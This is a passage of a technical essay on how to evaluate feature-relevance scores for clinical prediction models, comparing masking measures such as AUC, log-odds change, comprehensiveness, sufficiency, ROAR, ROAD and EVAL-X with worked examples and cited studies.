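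The AUC depends only on how patients are ranked by predicted risk, so it stays the same if masking lowers everyone's log-odds by the same amount. If that amount is 2, a predicted risk of 50% drops to 12%, and one of 20% drops to 3%. These predictions would be too low to use for deciding whom to treat.

Masking an input that shifts every patient's predicted risk equally doesn't change the AUC, because the patients' ranking stays the same. AUC is therefore suitable for finding which inputs help the model rank patients, but it can miss inputs that a particular patient's prediction depends on.

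### Which measure answers which question

| Measure | Question | Needs true outcomes | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fall in AUC | Did the model need these inputs to rank cases above non-cases? | Yes | Any change that keeps patients in order |
| Change in log-odds | How strongly did these inputs push the prediction? | No | Whether the push made a practical difference |
| Change in probability | How far did the predicted risk move? | No | Strong evidence in patients near 0% or 100% |
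| Share of alerts that flip | Would the alarm still have sounded? | No | Changes that don't cross the threshold |
| Calibration | Do predicted risks still match how often the event happens? | Yes | Damage to the sorting of patients |
| Comprehensiveness | Does the prediction change without the top inputs? | No | Evidence that other inputs duplicate |
| Sufficiency | Do the top inputs support the prediction alone? | No | Whether the prediction needed them |
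| Area under the masking curve | Did the damage come early? | Only if the curve plots the AUC | The amount of masking at which it came |

An average change in probability, like an average of probability scores, mostly reflects patients in the middle of the risk range. A fall of 2 in the log-odds takes one patient from 50% to 12%, but another only from 98% to 87%. The choice between probability and log-odds matters less for a single patient. Hama and colleagues prove that in logistic regression, ranking inputs by their contributions to the log-odds also gives the best possible masking curve for the probability. But when a tester averages over many patients, that choice can change which method scores better.

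The result also depends on whether the tester records the signed change in the prediction or only its size. In *Explaining a Series of Models by Propagating Shapley Values*, Chen, Lundberg and Lee (2021) mask inputs with positive scores and inputs with negative scores in separate tests, so that the expected direction of the change is clear. Averaging absolute changes is more convenient when a ranking mixes positive and negative scores, but the average also counts predictions that moved in the wrong direction.

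The share of flipped alerts is the easiest measure to explain to a clinician, but it depends heavily on how close patients are to the threshold. Crabbé and van der Schaar count flips over all patients, as the accuracy of the masked predictions against the model's original ones. They also report a cross-entropy, which responds to changes in predicted risk that don't flip a prediction. Accuracy is a weak measure for rare outcomes. If a model predicts death for 5% of patients, cancelling all of those predictions still leaves an accuracy of 95%. It is better to count flips among the alerts and report new alerts separately.

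Calibration is more useful for checking the replacement than for judging the ranking. A replacement that acts as evidence of good or poor health shifts the average predicted risk away from the true rate, regardless of how good the ranking is.

One reasonable response is to report several measures. *Explaining Time Series via Contrastive and Locally Sparse Perturbations* (2024) reports accuracy, cross-entropy, sufficiency and comprehensiveness for a mortality model with 20% of the data masked. *Learning Perturbations to Explain Time Series Predictions* (2023) also masks 20% in its main tables, and plots cross-entropy for other percentages. The tester should still name the main measure in advance, to avoid emphasizing whichever one gives the most flattering result.

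### Six patients, masked with a global ranking

A small example makes the differences concrete. An invented model has four inputs, each either present (1) or absent (0), and

$$\text{log-odds} = -3 + 2A + 1.5B + C + 0.5D$$

| Patient | Inputs present | Log-odds | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Case 1 | A, B | 0.5 | 62% |
| Case 2 | A, C | 0 | 50% |
| Case 3 | B, D | −1 | 27% |
| Control 1 | B | −1.5 | 18% |
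| Control 2 | C, D | −1.5 | 18% |
| Control 3 | C | −2 | 12% |

Every case has a higher predicted risk than every control, so the AUC is 1. The model is linear in the log-odds, so gradient × input is exact when masking replaces an input with zero. An input's score is its weight when the input is present and zero when it is absent. For instance, B has a weight of 1.5 and occurs in three of the six patients, so its mean relevance is $3 \times 1.5 / 6 = 0.75$.

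The table shows the effect of masking one input in all six patients. The last column gives the average fall in log-odds among cases minus the average fall among controls.

| Input masked | Mean relevance | Fall in mean log-odds | AUC after masking | Cases minus controls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B | 0.750 | 0.750 | 0.778 | 0.500 |
| A | 0.667 | 0.667 | 0.611 | 1.333 |
| C | 0.500 | 0.500 | 1.000 | −0.333 |
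| D | 0.167 | 0.167 | 0.944 | 0 |

The row for masking A can be checked by hand. Masking A leaves the cases at −1.5, −2 and −1, while the controls stay at −1.5, −1.5 and −2. Each pair in which the case scores above the control counts as 1, and each tie counts as 0.5. The first case scores above one control and ties with two, for 2. The second ties with one control, for 0.5, and the third scores above all three, for 3. The total is 5.5 out of nine pairs, which gives an AUC of 0.611.

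B ranks first, but masking A lowers the AUC more. Mean relevance exactly predicts the fall in mean log-odds, so the scores are not wrong. Masking A lowers the AUC more because only cases have A, whereas masking B lowers the predicted risk of a control as well as cases. In this example, the last column puts the inputs in the same order as the fall in AUC when each is masked. A tester could rank by that column, but would have to compute it in different patients because it uses the outcomes.

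The four AUCs average 0.833, so masking the top-ranked input does only slightly more damage than masking a random one. Masking the top two inputs, A and B, lowers the AUC to 0.333, far below the average of 0.713 over all six possible pairs.

| Pair masked | AUC |
|---|---|
| A, B | 0.333 |
| A, C | 0.667 |
| A, D | 0.667 |
| B, D | 0.722 |
| B, C | 0.944 |
| C, D | 0.944 |

The same ranking is second of four when the tester masks one input and first of six when the tester masks two. A paper that reported only one of these results could make the ranking look better or worse, depending on which one it reported.

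An AUC of 0.333 is worse than guessing. It occurs because C raises the predicted risk but is more common among these controls than among the cases. With A and B masked, the ranking depends mostly on C, so controls tend to rank above cases. Masking C as well raises the AUC to 0.5.

So masking can raise the AUC even if the model uses the input exactly as its relevance scores indicate. *A scalable approach for developing clinical risk prediction applications in different hospitals* (2021) masked groups of inputs in models for delirium, sepsis and acute kidney injury at four hospitals. Masking gender changed the AUC by between −0.10 and +0.04 percentage points, and the paper attributes rises to overfitting. Overfitting may be the cause, but masking would also raise the AUC if the input happened to move predictions in the wrong direction for the test patients, and changes this small could easily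 be due to chance.

When inputs are masked in relevance order, the AUC starts at 1 and then goes to 0.778, 0.333, 0.5 and 0.5. If these values are plotted against the share of inputs masked and joined with straight lines, the area under the curve is 0.590. A random order averages 0.720, and an order that starts with A and then B scores 0.549. The area combines the weak result for masking one input with the strong result for masking two, so it is useful for a single comparison between methods but doesn't show whether the first few inputs are right. Every curve also ends at 0.5, because all patients tie when every input is masked, so the last point can't distinguish one ranking from another.

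*MIMIC-IF* (2021) uses this measure to compare explanations of in-hospital mortality models, with one curve for the AUC and another for the area under the precision-recall curve, which is more sensitive to false alarms when deaths are rare. It takes a lower area to mean a better importance ranking. The six-patient example suggests a narrower interpretation, because the order with the lower area was better for finding the features the model needs to sort patients, but slightly worse for finding the features that change its predictions.

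### The same patients, masked with local rankings

Now the tester masks each patient's own top-ranked input, which is A for the first two cases, B for the third case and the first control, and C for the other two controls. The cases drop to −1.5, −2 and −2.5, and the controls to −3, −2.5 and −3. The third case now ties with the second control, and no other pair is affected, so the AUC is 8.5/9, or 0.944.

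The fair comparison is to mask one random input from those present in each patient. Two of the controls have only one input, so they lose it whether masking is random or by rank. The other four patients have two each, which gives 16 equally likely combinations of masked inputs. The average AUC across these combinations is also exactly 0.944.

| Measure | Own top input masked | One random recorded input masked |
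|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.944 | 0.944 |
| Fall in mean log-odds | 1.50 | 1.25 |
| Fall in mean predicted risk | 0.221 | 0.189 |
| Alerts cancelled, threshold 20% | 3 of 3 | 2 of 3 |

A ranking that is correct for every patient looks no better than chance when judged by the AUC. Ten of the 16 masks, counting the ranked mask itself, lower the AUC at least as much as the ranked mask. However, the ranked mask lowers the mean log-odds more than any of the other 15.

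The AUC misses the difference because a local mask removes each patient's strongest evidence. Predicted risk falls for cases and controls alike, and most patients keep their place in the risk order. A test of a local ranking should therefore report the change in predicted risk, with the AUC as an optional extra. Excluding the two patients who have only one input would make the result clearer, with a fall of 1.625 for the ranked mask and 1.25 for the random one.

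The choice of measure also affects comparisons on real data. In *Temporal Dependencies in Feature Importance for Time Series Prediction*, Leung, Rooke and colleagues (2021) introduced WinIT, a relevance score, and tested it on a network that predicts death from 48 hours of intensive-care data. They masked each patient's 50 highest-scoring readings, along with all later readings of the same variable. They recorded the fall in AUC, which was 0.81 before masking, and the average absolute change in the prediction, which can be calculated without the true outcomes.

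| Ranking | Fall in AUC | Average change in prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | 0.020 | 0.027 |
| FIT | 0.073 | 0.070 |
| Dynamask | 0.082 | 0.076 |
| WinIT | 0.099 | 0.079 |

The two measures give the same order here, but WinIT leads Dynamask, the method of Crabbé and van der Schaar, by 21% on the AUC and by only 4% on the change in prediction. The 4% gap is 0.003, which is smaller than the standard deviation of either result across five training runs (0.004). WinIT may be better at finding the readings that help to separate the patients who die from those who survive, but the evidence that it is better at finding what changes individual predictions is much weaker.

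Leung and colleagues also masked the top 5% of readings pooled over the whole test set. With pooled masking, some patients can lose many readings and others none, so the AUC may fall partly because the mask concentrates on high-risk patients. In the six-patient example, the two largest scores are both for input A and both belong to cases. Masking those two gives an AUC of 0.611, compared with 0.944 when every patient loses their own top input.

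Measures can be checked on simulated data, where the important readings are known. Tonekaboni, Joshi and colleagues (2020), who introduced FIT in *What went wrong and when?*, generated time series in which the outcome depends on one variable while the system is in one state and on a different variable in the other. FIT identified the important readings best and also caused the largest fall in AUC, at 0.71. But the fall in AUC ranked two other methods in the wrong order. Gradient SHAP was slightly worse than chance at identifying the important readings but lowered the AUC by 0.252, while integrated gradients was a little better than chance and lowered it by only 0.043.

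The fall in AUC looks unreliable in this experiment partly because of the answer key. The key labels a reading as important only at the moment the state changes, although the outcome depends on the relevant variable at every step. This lowers the rating of a score that highlights later readings of that variable, even if the network uses them. The experiment is better evidence that the AUC and this particular key measure different things than that the fall in AUC is unreliable.

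### Comprehensiveness and sufficiency

Comprehensiveness and sufficiency are standard names for two changes in predicted probability. PyHealth, an open-source Python library for clinical prediction models, defines them as

$$\text{COMP} = \frac{1}{|Q|}\sum_{q \in Q}\big[p_c(x) - p_c(x \setminus x_{:q})\big] \qquad \text{SUFF} = \frac{1}{|Q|}\sum_{q \in Q}\big[p_c(x) - p_c(x_{:q})\big]$$

$p_c$ is the probability of the class that the model originally predicted, $x_{:q}$ is the record with only its top $q$% of inputs, and $x \setminus x_{:q}$ is the record without them. By default, the shares $Q$ are 1, 5, 10, 20 and 50%, and removed inputs are replaced with zero. Good relevance scores give high comprehensiveness, because removing the top inputs should change the prediction, and low sufficiency, because the top inputs alone should support it.

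For the first of the six patients, masking A lowers the predicted risk from 62% to 18%, so comprehensiveness for the top input is 0.440. Keeping A and masking B gives a risk of 27%, so sufficiency is 0.354. If the ranking had wrongly put B first, the two numbers would swap and both measures would be worse.

Sufficiency uses the same calculation as comprehensiveness but masks the inputs at the bottom of the ranking. Keeping the top 10% means masking the other 90%, and the resulting record may not resemble any real patient's. Both measures therefore need a random baseline, which for sufficiency keeps a random 10% of the inputs.

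The two measures can disagree about which ranking is better. *Temporal Island Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Clinical Time-Series Models* (2026) reports both for mortality models, at several shares of top-ranked features. The three results below are for one model trained on intensive-care records from MIMIC-III, a public database from a Boston hospital, with the top 10% of features masked or kept.

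| Ranking | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) | Sufficiency (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | 0.057 | 0.164 |
| Attention weights | 0.045 | 0.091 |
| TimeSHAP | 0.005 | 0.029 |

Integrated gradients is the best of the three by comprehensiveness and the worst by sufficiency. TimeSHAP's top inputs seem to be almost enough to produce the prediction on their own, yet removing them hardly changes it. This would happen if the remaining inputs carried the same evidence, as in the kidney alarm that sounds for either creatinine or urea. The removed inputs might also push the risk in opposite directions and cancel out. The table has no random ranking, so we also can't tell whether 0.005 is better than chance.

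Comprehensiveness also depends on the share of inputs masked. For the paper's own method, it rises from 0.082 at 10% to 0.200 at 30%, then falls to 0.146 at 50%, presumably because the inputs masked after the first 30% had been lowering the predicted probability. The method's lead over integrated gradients is 0.099 at 30% but only 0.036 at 50%. An average over shares hides these differences, so the result for each share is worth publishing.

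Fan, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *A Practical Guide Towards Interpreting Time-Series Deep Clinical Predictive Models*, combine the two into one score for their PyHealth benchmark:

$$\text{COMP} \times (1 - \text{SUFF})$$

With the numbers above, this gives 0.048 for integrated gradients, 0.041 for attention and 0.005 for TimeSHAP. This is the same order as comprehensiveness alone gives, because $1 - \text{SUFF}$ is close to 1 for all three. Also, when comprehensiveness is negative, worse sufficiency raises the score. A ranking with a comprehensiveness of −0.02 scores −0.02 if its sufficiency is a perfect 0, but −0.01 if its sufficiency is a poor 0.5. Reporting comprehensiveness and sufficiency separately avoids both problems.

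PyHealth treats scores as probably poor, and prints a warning, when sufficiency exceeds comprehensiveness. This is too strict. Suppose a model adds 0.1 to the log-odds for each of a patient's 20 codes. Removing any two codes lowers the log-odds by 0.2, and keeping only two lowers them by 1.8. With two codes selected, sufficiency therefore exceeds comprehensiveness however the codes are ranked, even if the scores correctly give every code equal relevance.

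The meaning of "top 10%" also needs checking. PyHealth's code picks the top share separately within each type of input, such as diagnoses and laboratory values, and counts every position in the row, including padding. If a patient has 20 codes in a row padded to 200 positions, 10% is 20 positions. When all the codes have positive scores and the padding scores zero, the top 10% contains every code the patient has. PyHealth then restores the first code, because some models cannot run on an empty record. Masking a random 10% of the 200 positions would remove only about two codes, so the comparison would be badly unfair.

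### Masks that depend on the outcome

The example of the six patients shows that the AUC can fail to reflect a correct ranking. The AUC can also show very large damage in a model that has learned nothing.

Suppose every patient has one input that adds 1 to the log-odds and one that subtracts 1. Everyone's log-odds are 0, so all patients tie and the AUC is 0.5. If we mask the +1 in the cases and the −1 in the controls, the cases drop to −1 and the controls rise to +1, so every control outranks every case and the AUC is 0. Masking one of the two inputs at random would leave the AUC at 0.5 on average.

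The model can't predict the outcome at all, even though the ranking appears to identify exactly what the model relies on to do so. The information about the outcome came from the tester, who used the true outcomes to decide what to mask. Keeping only those inputs would be just as misleading, because every case would score +1 and every control −1, for a perfect AUC of 1.

This is easy to do by accident. Software for relevance scores often requires the user to choose which class to explain, and the recorded outcome can seem the natural choice. In a two-class model, the scores for survival are the scores for death with the signs reversed. Explaining the true class therefore ranks the +1 first in patients who died and the −1 first in those who survived. *Don't be fooled* (2023) calls this label leakage and proves that such an explanation can predict the outcome better than the full set of inputs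 does.

Relevance scores that explain the model's error also depend on the true outcome. Chen and colleagues computed such scores for the loss, which measures how wrong a prediction is. Masking the inputs that most reduced the loss raised the loss far more than masking by ordinary scores did. Masking the inputs that increased the loss improved the predictions, which masking by ordinary scores could not do.

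Some of that advantage is guaranteed. In the model with +1 and −1, each patient's loss is 0.693. Masking the input that supports the true outcome raises it to 1.313, and masking the other lowers it to 0.313, although neither input has any predictive value. A large effect on the loss from such masks therefore isn't evidence that ordinary relevance scores are faithful. Chen and colleagues did put the loss scores to good use in debugging. When they recorded weight in pounds instead of kilograms in some of the survey data, the scores exposed the error among people who had died.

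Using outcomes to choose the patients is less of a problem than using them to choose the mask. For example, the SepsisLens test covered only correct alerts, so its result may not hold for false ones, but it treated the ranked and random masks alike and measured the change in each alert's probability. A global mask is also safer because it covers the same inputs in every patient, so the model cannot use the mask to identify cases.

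One can check whether outcomes influence local masks by shuffling the outcomes between patients, recomputing the masks and comparing them with the originals. If any mask has changed, the outcome is influencing it.

### PyHealth's rule for negative predictions

For a patient it classes as negative, PyHealth multiplies every score by −1 before masking, so that the inputs that most lower the risk come first. It then measures how much the predicted risk rises after masking. This is sensible, though it resembles the earlier mistake, because if the model predicts that a patient will survive, masking the evidence for survival should make it less confident.

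Whether the rule is safe depends on what makes a patient "negative". In PyHealth, a function called a sample filter determines this from only the model's predicted probabilities and the type of classifier, without the true outcome. In the model with +1 and −1, every patient has a predicted risk of exactly 50%, so the filter would treat them all alike. Every patient would lose the same input, and the AUC would remain 0.5.

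The rule passes that test, but its masks still depend on the prediction, so they are unsuitable for measuring the AUC. If the model is given a third input that contributes +0.1 in 80% of cases and 20% of controls, and −0.1 in everyone else, its AUC becomes 0.80. If the tester then masks the +1 in patients above 50% and the −1 in those below, the first group's total drops to −0.9, the second group's rises to +0.9, and the AUC falls to 0.20. Masking the +1 in everyone leaves the AUC at 0.80. The relevance scores are correct both times, so the difference comes entirely from the sign rule. *Don't be fooled* makes the related point that explanations of the predicted class may reveal that class and leave out evidence against it. PyHealth avoids the problem by measuring each patient's own change in probability.

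The rule is switched off by default. The default filter marks patients with a predicted risk below 50% as "ignore", not "negative", and leaves them out of the average, although according to the documentation the metrics evaluate both positive and negative predictions of a two-class model. In the six-patient example, only the first two cases would count. In a hospital where 5% of patients die, few may reach 50%, and the published figure would then describe only the patients the model rates at highest risk. PyHealth warns the user when fewer than 10% of patients count.

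To include the others, the user has to write a filter that marks them as negative. Even then, the result may be uninformative for patients whose recorded inputs all raise the risk. The third case has B and D and a risk of 27%. Reversing the signs gives B −1.5 and D −0.5, while the absent inputs A and C stay at zero and so rank first. Masking them changes nothing, so the patient adds a zero to the average however good the scores are. It is better to report results separately for patients above and below the threshold, and to say how many in each group had any evidence to mask.

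## Retraining the model on masked data

The tests above keep the model's weights fixed, so part of any drop in performance may occur because the model was not trained on masked records. To avoid this problem, the tester trains a new model on records masked in the same way and measures that model's performance instead. Hooker and colleagues named this procedure ROAR, for "remove and retrain".

1. Train a model and compute relevance scores for every record in both the training and the test data.
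2. Mask the top-ranked share of inputs, say 30%, in every record of both sets.
3. Train a new model of the same design from scratch on the masked training records.
4. Measure its performance on the masked test records.
5. Repeat for other shares and for random rankings, with several training runs each.

If the ranking is good, the new model should perform worse than one trained on randomly masked records.

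### Popular methods that lost to a random ranking

Hooker and colleagues applied ROAR to three large collections of photographs, producing 540 masked data sets and training five networks on each. The results from random masking alone strongly supported retraining. The original network identified 76.7% of ImageNet photographs correctly. Masking a random 90% of the pixels cut this to 0.5%, but a network retrained on photographs masked this way reached 63.5%. The remaining pixels therefore still carried most of the information, and most of the original network's drop in accuracy came from unfamiliar inputs.

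| Ranking | Accuracy with 90% masked, after retraining (lower is better) |
|---|---|
| Random | 63.5% |
| Edge detector that ignores the model | 65.9% |
| Gradient | 66.8% |
| Integrated gradients | 68.2% |
| Guided backpropagation | 70.4% |
| Squared gradients averaged over noisy copies | 11.1% |

The three basic methods (gradient, integrated gradients and guided backpropagation) all did worse than chance, and this became the paper's best-known finding. It is limited evidence about gradient × input, because Hooker and colleagues did not test that method. They also ranked pixels by signed score. When they squared the scores first, which gives the same order as absolute size, the basic methods did slightly better than random. Part of the failure therefore came from ranking pixels with strongly negative scores last.

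### From one model to any model

Retraining changes what the test measures. With $f$ for the original model and $g$ for any model of the same design, the two quantities are roughly

$$\text{AUC of } f \text{ on masked data} \qquad \text{and} \qquad \max_g\ \text{AUC of } g \text{ on masked data}$$

The first depends on what this model uses. The second depends on what any such model could learn from the inputs that remain.

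Suppose creatinine and urea carry the same information about kidney failure, and a model uses creatinine and ignores urea. A faithful ranking puts creatinine first, and masking it makes the original model's predictions much worse. A model retrained without creatinine learns to use urea, so its AUC doesn't change and the faithful ranking looks worthless. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge that unchanged performance can mean either that the masked inputs were uninformative or that other inputs duplicate them.

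Their own demonstration on artificial data shows how far the two quantities can differ. Each record has 16 inputs, generated as

$$x = \frac{a z}{10} + d\,\eta + \frac{\epsilon}{10}, \qquad y = 1 \text{ if } z > 0$$

The vector $a$ is zero for 12 of the 16 inputs, so only the other four contain the signal $z$. All 16 share the noise term $d\eta$, and each also has its own noise $\epsilon$. Hooker and colleagues tested the worst possible ranking by masking the 12 uninformative inputs first. Accuracy fell quickly without retraining, which they count as a false success for a bad ranking, but with retraining it stayed high until 75% of the inputs were masked.

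But the original least-squares model does use those 12 inputs. It estimates the shared noise from them and subtracts it from the other four, so masking them leaves the noise in. Both tests were therefore correct, the one with fixed weights about the model and the one with retraining about the data.

In *Evaluating the Faithfulness of Importance Measures in NLP*, Madsen, Meade and colleagues (2021) address duplicated information with a recursive version of ROAR. After each round of masking and retraining, they compute new relevance scores from the retrained model and mask its top inputs as well. In the kidney example, urea would get a high score in the second round. They tested the method on text classifiers, including two that used long hospital notes to identify diabetes and anaemia. On the diabetes notes, gradient-based masking beat random masking only in the recursive version. From the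 second round on, however, the scores describe a retrained model instead of the one they were meant to explain.

DiffROAR, from Shah, Jain and Netrapalli (2021), in *Do Input Gradients Highlight Discriminative Features?*, trains one new model on only the top-ranked inputs and another on only the bottom-ranked ones:

$$\text{DiffROAR} = \text{accuracy}(\text{top } k \text{ kept}) - \text{accuracy}(\text{bottom } k \text{ kept})$$

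A random ranking scores zero on average, so a negative score means the ranking is worse than chance. Shah and colleagues found that ranking features by the size of the gradient can fail badly for ordinary image networks but works reasonably well for networks trained to resist small adversarial changes to their inputs.

They also built images with a digit in one half and a meaningless pattern in the other. The gradients of ordinary networks highlighted both halves, because in other images the digit appeared where the pattern was. A health-record model could similarly have a large gradient for a diagnosis code that matters only in other patients. Multiplying the gradient by the input helps, because codes absent from a patient's record then score zero.

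### Retraining on intensive-care records

In *Interpretability and fairness evaluation of deep learning models on MIMIC-IV dataset* (2022), the published version of *MIMIC-IF*, Meng, Trinh and colleagues applied ROAR to predictions of death in hospital. They used the first 24 hours of 43,005 intensive-care stays, with 164 variables per hour, or 3,936 values per patient. They ranked each patient's values by the absolute size of their scores, replaced the top 10%, 20% and so on with training means, and retrained the model each time.

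The main measure was the area under the precision-recall curve (AUPRC). The table gives the area under the masking curve, which plots AUPRC against the share masked, so lower is better. IMV-LSTM is a recurrent network that learns weights for variables and hours, and TCN is a convolutional network for sequences.

| Ranking | IMV-LSTM | Transformer | TCN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.669 | 0.662 | 0.605 |
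| Integrated gradients | 0.465 | 0.588 | 0.593 |
| Gradient averaged over noisy copies | 0.475 | 0.578 | 0.581 |
| Feature ablation | 0.408 | 0.425 | 0.479 |
| ArchDetect | 0.382 | 0.379 | 0.446 |
| Occlusion | 0.684 | 0.653 | 0.609 |

Integrated gradients did far better than random on IMV-LSTM, scoring 0.465 against 0.669 for random. On the TCN, the best gradient method scored 0.581 against 0.605 for random, and Meng and colleagues judge the gradient methods no better than a random guess on that network. The table doesn't report the spread between training runs, so it isn't clear whether the gap of 0.024 is real. Duplicated information can't fully explain the weak result, because ArchDetect, which changes inputs and measures the response, scored 0.446 on the same network.

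Random masking was a lenient control in this study because, as in Mishra and colleagues' heart-trace test, scattered masks leave neighbouring readings in place. Masking a random half of the values leaves about 12 of each variable's 24 hourly readings. Meng and colleagues had also filled in missing readings from earlier or later ones, which made many neighbouring readings identical. Masking the full histories of randomly chosen variables would be a stricter control.

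Gradient × input was not among the methods tested, and its results could well differ from those of integrated gradients. The large difference between IMV-LSTM and the TCN is a reason to test each new model separately.

### A 2026 benchmark that includes gradient × input

Katakam (2026), in *AGOP-IxG*, does test gradient × input, both against known answers and with ROAR. The proposed method, AGOP-IxG, modifies the gradient $g$ before the multiplication:

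$$R(x) = (x - \bar{x}) \odot (M_K\, g), \qquad M = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} g_i g_i^\top$$

Here $\odot$ is elementwise multiplication, $\bar{x}$ is the training mean, and $g_i$ is the gradient for training record $i$. $M_K$ keeps only the strongest directions of $M$, which filters out gradient directions that rarely matter across the training data.

To compare the scores with known answers, Katakam generated three artificial tasks with 20 inputs, only five or six of which affected the outcome. The middle columns of the table below give the rank correlation between the scores and the true contributions. The last two columns give the area under the ROAR masking curve for accuracy, with up to 50% of inputs masked, on two real data sets, one about income and the other about credit-card default. SHAP averages an input's effect over many combinations of the other inputs, and LIME fits a simple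 linear model around each record.

| Method | Linear task | Sparse nonlinear task | Interaction task | Income, ROAR | Credit, ROAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AGOP-IxG | 0.707 | 0.516 | 0.534 | 0.4005 | 0.3787 |
| SHAP | 0.642 | 0.511 | 0.466 | 0.3974 | 0.3755 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.559 | 0.403 | 0.432 | 0.3940 | 0.3813 |
| Gradient × input | 0.521 | 0.400 | 0.431 | 0.3942 | 0.3834 |
| LIME | 0.696 | 0.358 | 0.230 | 0.3951 | 0.3743 |

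Gradient × input had the lowest correlation on the linear task and the second lowest on the other two, just behind integrated gradients. It also gave 30% to 54% of its total relevance to inputs with no effect on the outcome. However, the answer key describes how Katakam generated the data, and a network may have learned something else. On the two nonlinear tasks, the networks fitted every training label, including the randomly wrong ones, probably by using the irrelevant inputs. Some of the relevance on those inputs may therefore be faithful to what the networks learned.

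The methods nearly tied under ROAR. Their areas (lower is better) differ by at most 0.0065 on the income data and 0.0091 on the credit data. AGOP-IxG, which led on all three artificial tasks, came last on the income data. Katakam suggests that averaging over patients or customers to get a global ranking discards the local detail that the method captures well.

Another likely reason is that masking did little damage under any ranking. If accuracy on the income data had stayed at its original 81.5% throughout, the area would have been 0.4075. The corresponding area for the credit data is 0.387. Gradient × input scored 0.3942 on the income data and 0.3834 on the credit data. The benchmark has no random ranking, so these small losses could be close to what random masking would produce.

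On the income data, accuracy rose to about 82% after the top 5–10% of inputs were removed, for every method except LIME. Katakam attributes this to correlated inputs that can replace the missing ones, which explains why accuracy didn't fall but not why it rose. Overfitting may also have contributed, since the networks had no dropout (a common safeguard against it) and fewer inputs leave less noise to memorise.

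### Reading the answer from the blanks

When each patient has a different mask, the pattern of masked inputs can itself reveal the outcome. A retrained model can learn to use that pattern, which the original model never learned to do.

Suppose every patient has a high value for exactly one of two markers, A and B. Patients with a high A die and those with a high B survive. The model's log-odds of death are $3A - 3B$, where each marker is 1 if high and 0 if normal. Gradient × input gives A a score of 3 in the patients who die and B a score of −3 in those who survive, so ranking by absolute size correctly puts the high marker first in every patient.

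| Replacement | Patients who die (A, B) | Patients who survive (A, B) | AUC after retraining | AUC after random masking and retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 0.5 | 0.875 |
| Special blank code | blank, 0 | 0, blank | 1 | 1 |

If masked features are set to zero, the ranking passes easily because all patients look the same after masking. If they are replaced with a blank code, the retrained model learns that a blank A means death, and its AUC is perfect. The ranking then appears to have found nothing, even though it is right for every patient.

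Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022), in *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods*, measured this leakage in small photographs from ten classes. They trained a network on the masks alone, without any pixel values. It reached almost 80% accuracy, compared with 85% for a network that saw the full images. They express the problem in terms of mutual information $I$, the amount that one quantity reveals about another. With $C$ for the class, $M$ for the mask and $x'$ for the masked image,

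$$I(x';C) = I(C;x' \mid M) + I(C;M) - I(C;M \mid x')$$

The left side is the information a retrained model can learn. The first term on the right is the information in the remaining values, which the tester wants to measure. The second is the information in the mask, and the third subtracts the part of the mask's information that the masked image doesn't reveal. A fixed replacement value makes the mask easy to recognise, so the third term is close to zero and the model can learn nearly all of the mask's information.

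This leakage makes good rankings look bad in ROAR. It may have contributed to the poor results for gradients in 2018 and for the TCN in intensive care, since both studies replaced masked inputs with fixed values and used a separate mask for each record. Katakam's test avoids the leakage by masking the same inputs in every record.

### Hiding the mask, or training on random ones

Rong and colleagues' solution, ROAD ("remove and debias"), makes the mask hard to see. It replaces each missing pixel with a weighted average of its neighbours plus a little noise. The weights are one-sixth for each of the four direct neighbours and one-twelfth for each of the four diagonal ones. When neighbouring pixels are also missing, the method solves for all the missing values together.

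With fixed replacement values, masking the most relevant pixels first and masking the least relevant first ranked eight relevance methods in unrelated orders (rank correlation −0.01). With ROAD's replacement, the correlation rose to 0.61. Retraining also no longer made much difference to the ranking. When the most relevant pixels were masked first, the correlation between results with and without retraining rose from 0.15 to 0.84. ROAD therefore omits retraining, which cut the time to evaluate one method from 3,903 seconds to 33. *Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution* (2026) still uses ROAD.

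Agreement between the two masking orders is encouraging, but the two tests could still share a bias. ROAD also requires inputs with informative neighbours, such as hourly vital signs. Diagnosis codes lack such neighbours, so a tester working with them would have to draw replacements from a model of the other inputs.

Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues (2021), in *Have We Learned to Explain?*, also retrain on masked data, but they choose the masks at random. They train a single evaluation model, EVAL-X, on records in which each input has a 50% chance of being masked. Random masks carry no information about the patient, so the model cannot learn to predict the outcome from which inputs are masked. The same model can then evaluate every relevance method, whereas ROAR needs new models for each one.

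One striking example of leakage is L2X, an explanation method that trains one network to select inputs and another to predict from the selection. On handwritten digits, L2X classified 96.0% of images correctly from a single selected pixel. The first network had recognised the digit and encoded it in the position of the selected pixel, which the second network used to make its prediction. EVAL-X classified only 11.4% correctly from the same pixels, about the same as guessing among ten digits. Gradient × input has no second network to pass information to, so its leakage is accidental and probably smaller.

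EVAL-X's training masks each of a patient's 3,936 values with a 50% chance. This almost always masks between 47% and 53% of them, so the model isn't trained on records that are 10% or 90% masked. Training with random masks also doesn't protect against masks chosen using the true outcome, which can select misleading values as well as blanks that reveal the outcome. EVAL-X normally learns to predict the outcome, so it too measures the information in the data. Training it to reproduce the original model's predictions, which Jethani and colleagues' definition allows, would bring it closer to the model under test.

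### Better scores with less information

Song, Cha and Seo (2026), in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, argue that a ranking can do better in ROAR while containing less information about the model. They start from the data processing inequality, a theorem that processing a signal cannot add information about its source. Let $Z$ stand for the model and explanation method, $A$ for the relevance scores of an input $X$, and $\tilde{A}$ for the same scores after some processing that doesn't consult the model or the data. Then

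$$I(Z;\tilde{A} \mid X) \le I(Z;A \mid X)$$

Their proof that ROAR can reward such processing uses two inputs, each an independent coin flip, and an outcome equal to the first. One model relies on input 1 and another relies on input 2, so a faithful ranking puts input 1 first for the first model and input 2 first for the second. Masking input 2 for the second model leaves input 1 available, and a retrained model can still predict the outcome perfectly. A ranking that always puts input 1 first contains no information about which model it describes, yet masking by it always reduces the retrained model to guessing. In clinical data, ranking inputs by their association with the outcome could outscore faithful rankings in the same way.

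Song and colleagues then blurred relevance maps for photographs, including maps from squared gradient × input scores. In 81 comparisons, one type of blurring improved the ROAR result 76 times and another 74 times. With ROAD, which hides the mask, they improved the result 78 and 76 times, so hiding the mask did not solve the problem.

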